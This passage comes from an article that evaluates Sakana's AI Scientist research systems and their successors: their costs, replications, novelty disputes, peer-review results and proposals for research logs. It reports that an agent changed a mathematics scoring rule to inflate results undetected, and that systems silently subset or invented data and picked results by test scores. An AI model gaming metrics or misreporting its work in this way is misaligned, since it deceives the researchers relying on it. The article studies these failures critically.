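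Neither figure is fixed. The template took 15 hours however many papers came out of it, so running fifty ideas instead of twelve would have lowered the average time per paper, and producing a single paper would have taken most of a working week. Both averages also rise with stricter checking. If only the three manuscripts without reported number errors count, the averages are $14 and more than 8 hours per paper, and those three may have had other faults.

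The evaluators conclude that the system works 3 to 11 times faster than a human. They estimate that a comparable paper would take an undergraduate 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, and they divide both ends of the combined range by 3.5. Nobody timed a person doing the task. An undergraduate did most of the work, so the undergraduate estimate is the closer comparison, and it gives a factor of about 6 to 11. The estimate for an experienced researcher gives 3 to 6. It is unclear whether the estimates include writing the experiment code from scratch. A student who wrote seven papers from one template would also save time, which would reduce the system's advantage.

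The claim also concerns human labour, not running time. *AI Scientist in Practice* wrongly cites the 3.5 hours as running time. Its own runs took about 3 hours of machine time each, after 7 hours of setup. The system probably still saves labour, but in producing papers that the evaluators would not want published.

### Why they still called it a milestone

Beel and colleagues found that the system fell short of Sakana's promises. They called it "at best, an advanced research assistant that requires a lot of supervision" and said that tools of this kind had little practical value at the time. But they considered it a big advance from a few years earlier, when AI could barely write coherent text. One program could now go from an idea to a complete manuscript for a few dollars, which they found remarkable even though the manuscript was bad. In August 2025, Beel's Intelligent Systems Group still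 described the system as "both flawed and remarkable".

Beel, Kan and Baumgart call the AI Scientist a milestone towards Artificial Research Intelligence, AI whose research is indistinguishable from a human's. The definition doesn't specify who must be unable to tell the difference. The system was, by their account, already close to meeting it for an instructor skimming a stack of assignments, but it was far from meeting it for a specialist who reads the code.

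The favourable verdict also depends on a forecast. Beel, Kan and Baumgart regarded the faults as "technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers" and expected that such systems could soon match dedicated master's or doctoral students. They based this forecast on how quickly language models were improving and on research tools that Google and OpenAI had just released. Their own experiments could not support it, because they tested one model at one point in time.

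## How far the findings reach and what later systems changed

### Repeating and widening the test

The closest repeat of the test also came from the University of Siegen. In July 2025, Artur Papoyan, a student there, described eight runs of the AI Scientist in *AI Scientist in Practice*, his report for a machine-learning course that Beel taught with Lukas Wegmeth.

Three of the eight runs (38%) failed because of programming errors, compared with 42% in the original test. None of the five ideas that Papoyan assessed was new, but the system labelled four of them novel. The five finished papers cost about €9 each and had a median of four references. One paper, on batch sizes, discussed the Transformer, a network design irrelevant to its topic. Some papers had the name of an image file where a plot should have been.

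Papoyan used the same version of GPT-4o, film ratings and kind of algorithm, and gave the system almost the same goal. His runs therefore show that the original results were repeatable, but not that they hold for other subjects or stronger models. The two tests together had 8 failures in 20 attempts (95% Wilson interval 22% to 61%), so the failure rate is uncertain even for this one task.

Papoyan judged novelty from general knowledge rather than a literature search, which was good enough for textbook techniques such as early stopping. The bigger gap is the lack of results on false numbers, the most damaging fault in the original papers. He planned to check whether the figures in each abstract matched the tables but doesn't report what he found, so the replication provides no new evidence on the earlier estimate that four papers in seven contain wrong or invented numbers.

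In a broader test from August 2026, *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal ran four research systems on the same 15 proposals in AI safety and machine learning. The systems included the first AI Scientist and its successor, AI Scientist-v2, which needs no template. Three newer language models then scored the papers from 1 to 5. Every paper from either version of the AI Scientist received a combined score of 1, while papers from FARS, a commercial rival, averaged 2.27.

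These scores suggest that the weak papers were not limited to recommender systems. But the comparison is poor evidence for ranking the systems. FARS had written the proposals, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal chose only those for which FARS had also released data. The four systems they ran all used GPT-4o, which was more than two years old by then. Each AI Scientist paper was also three separate papers that a language model had merged into one. No human expert scored the papers, and the reviewers disagreed. GPT-5.4 gave the first AI Scientist an average of 1.87 and FARS only slightly more.

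### Are the ideas new?

Beel and colleagues criticised the novelty check mainly for passing techniques that any specialist would recognise. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for borrowing that is harder to spot. They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to presume plagiarism and search for the source. Experts are usually asked to rate how novel an idea seems, but a reviewer who hasn't read the earlier paper can easily rate a copy as original.

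When an expert found a likely source, Gupta and Pruthi asked its authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed substantial borrowing in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including the unconfirmed cases raises the share to 36%.

Ten of the documents were AI Scientist papers, and the experts flagged three of them. One of the three was DualDiff, a paper on diffusion models. Byeongjun Park and his colleagues confirmed that it overlapped with their earlier work. With only ten papers, the 95% Wilson interval for the AI Scientist's flagged share runs from about 11% to 60%.

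In an August 2025 Nature news feature by the journalist Ananya, Sakana's team argued in reply that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. This is a reasonable objection to the word "plagiarism", because researchers often miss related work and experts who expect to find copying will probably find more of it. Park told Nature that the AI-generated manuscript closely resembled his method but was not similar enough to count as plagiarism. To settle the matter, experts would have to search just as hard for the sources of human-written papers.

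But the reply addresses a charge of misconduct, and the question for the AI Scientist is whether its ideas are new. If someone has already published a method, it isn't new, whatever the reason for the missing citation. The system also had a step meant to catch ideas that were already published, and DualDiff passed it. In their 2026 Nature paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Sakana's team has since listed the reuse of other people's ideas without proper credit among the dangers of automated research.

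### The workshop paper

Beel and colleagues called the system's faults "technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers". Sakana's best evidence for that view comes from AI Scientist-v2, which writes its own starting code, tries many versions of an experiment in parallel and builds on the most promising ones. It also uses a model that can see images to check its figures.

Sakana's team submitted three AI-generated papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two scored below it. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

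No human changed the text or code of these papers, but people chose which outputs went forward at every stage. They picked the final three partly by checking that the code ran and correctly carried out the idea, two points on which Beel and colleagues had found that the first system often failed. Sakana's team argue that without this selection the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but a user without an expert to choose among the papers would get the others as well. The successful paper shows what the system can produce, but estimating its usual quality requires knowing how many papers the team discarded.

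The workshop was less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. It also specialised in negative results, which favours a system whose methods often fail to beat the baseline, and the successful paper reported a negative result. Sakana's team reviewed the three papers themselves and judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

The new system no longer needed a template and met a real, if modest, standard of peer review. Its common failures still included naive ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. Beel, Kan and Baumgart had reported very similar problems a year earlier.

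### Do better models solve the problem?

Sakana's team also ran the AI Scientist with older and newer language models and found that the newer ones produced better papers. The trend was statistically significant, although each data point averaged only three or six papers. Sakana AI called the trend a "scaling law" and inferred that future versions would be substantially more capable.

The scores came from Sakana's own lenient automated reviewer, which reads only the finished paper, so it could score a newer model higher for describing an equally flawed experiment better. The trend is probably real, since newer models also write better code, but these scores can't show how much of the gain comes from better science.

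In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University tested AI Scientist-v2 and a rival, Agent Laboratory. The systems had to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of coloured shapes. The task was newly invented, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

Luo and colleagues found no clear sign that either system trained on the test data. But both often used only part of the data, or made up new data, without saying so in the paper. Both also chose which results to report partly by looking at the test scores. To show this, Luo and colleagues offered each system five candidate results and reversed their test scores while leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. A sound procedure would have made the same choices. After the reversal, AI Scientist-v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores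 nearly half the time.

The cause was a design decision to give the test scores to the part of the system that ranks results. That part therefore favours results that look good on the test, including those that do so by luck. This supports Beel and colleagues' view that the faults are technical, since a developer could withhold the scores. It also suggests that better models alone won't remove the faults, because the same inputs and instructions would still push a stronger model towards results with high test scores.

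AI Scientist-v2 did better in another comparison. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ARAC*, ranked it third of 11 systems, with 61.68 points out of 100, against 67.9 for the winner. All 11 used the same recent model, Kimi-K2.6, which probably explains part of the contrast with Ravideshik and Kejriwal's scores, which came from runs with GPT-4o. The tests also differ because Cui and colleagues gave each system the correct material from a human-written paper at the start of every stage, so a bad idea could not spoil the experiment that followed. They measured how closely the work resembled good human research and did not test whether a complete paper was true or new.

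### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana's third system appeared in October 2026. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that work in parallel, share what they learn and check their work against written criteria. A separate agent compares the claims in each paper with the data.

A later system can do much more than the program that Beel and colleagues tested. In one autonomous project, it improved a method for storing documents in a language model's weights. Several redesigns reached at most 51.7% accuracy on a retrieval test. The system then found that the method needed to choose the stored information according to the question. That change and two smaller ones raised accuracy to 98.0%. In another project, the system designed an optimisation program that matched or beat a standard method on five of seven unfamiliar control tasks.

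Sakana's researchers also wrote a paper with help from a development version of the system, and the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted it for a talk. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. Lange and colleagues stress that this was human research with an AI tool. People chose the topic, checked the code and results, and edited the text before submission. Their edits added words equal to 17.5% of the text's length and deleted 10.7%.

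The edits show which faults remained. The researchers added statistical tests and changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one to say that the two perform on par. They removed citations that did not support the claims and added the original work on the method that the paper extended, which the system had left out. The first AI Scientist had also left out the original work on e-fold cross-validation.

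A more worrying error occurred in an experiment on training a language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one set-up, the agent changed the scoring so that the model could answer several times and submit its most common answer. This raised the score without improving the training. Nobody had explicitly forbidden the change, and it passed the automatic checks. The researchers found it only by inspecting the runs by hand.

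The new system is in one respect a step back on novelty. Both earlier versions searched the literature before pursuing an idea. The Agentic Scientist has a dedicated search only at the writing stage, although its agents often use the web on their own. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures captures the novelty of ideas. In the mathematics experiment, the legitimate gains came mostly from combining published techniques, and Beel and colleagues had a similar complaint about the first system. The large evaluation of 70 research projects across five tasks again relied on Sakana's automated reviewer, whose scores correlated only moderately (0.44) with measured performance on the tasks.

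Other AI systems have made discoveries by searching through possible programs. Lange and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. FunSearch used a language model to guide the search and produced mathematical discoveries in 2024. AlphaEvolve extended the approach to algorithms and computing infrastructure in 2025.

These results suggest that AI can do more than rework known techniques, which supports Beel and colleagues' view that no fundamental barrier prevents this. But both systems work towards an objective fixed in advance, so a computer can score every attempt. The AI Scientist made its worst errors in its experiments and its reports of them, where a wrong result can look just like a right one.

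### Logs, labels and the risk of mass submissions

Beel, Kan and Baumgart expected such systems to remain in use and improve, so most of their advice was about how to adapt to them. In the Nature feature *What counts as plagiarism?*, Kan said, "We need to find the right way of using them". Besides the blind competition between human and AI papers, the evaluators proposed detailed research logs and labels for AI-written text. They also wanted publication venues to reject fully AI-generated papers for the time being.

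The proposal for research logs now has the strongest evidence behind it. Luo and colleagues built an AI auditor to look for faults such as hidden changes to the data. Its accuracy was 53.7% when it had only the paper, little better than guessing, and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code. They had planted some of the faults and given the auditor rules for each type, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones. But the improvement is consistent with the e-fold experiment, in which only the code showed that the system had never changed its setting. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues urged journals and conferences to require complete logs for AI-generated research, which suggests that few did so at the time.

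Practice has moved part of the way on the other proposals, though there is no sign that the evaluation was the cause:

- **Labels.** Sakana AI watermarks all its AI-generated papers and recommends that others do the same. A watermark of this kind identifies a whole paper, whereas Beel and colleagues wanted labels for the AI-written text itself, which would also cover papers with mixed authorship.
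- **Blind judging.** The ICLR workshop came close to the proposed competition, but with three papers from a single system. Sakana's team ran it at around the time Beel and colleagues published their proposal, so it was hardly a response to it.
- **No fully AI-generated papers.** Sakana's team withdrew the successful workshop paper because they did not want to set a precedent before the research community had agreed on standards. Other developers went ahead. Luo and colleagues note that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by the AI system Zochi for its main programme, although people had checked Zochi's work at three points.

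The evaluators also warned of mass submissions. At their estimate of $6 to $15 per paper, $1,000 would pay for roughly 70 to 170 papers, each needing a human reader. Jeff Clune, a co-author of the AI Scientist papers, shares the concern. He told Scientific American to expect "a lot of slop and garbage" in the very short term, before AI brings rapid scientific advances.

Luo and colleagues point out that, now that AI-generated papers have passed peer review, unscrupulous researchers have an incentive to pad their CVs by submitting questionable ones in bulk under their own names. Labeling rules would do little to stop them, because they could simply not admit that a machine wrote the paper.
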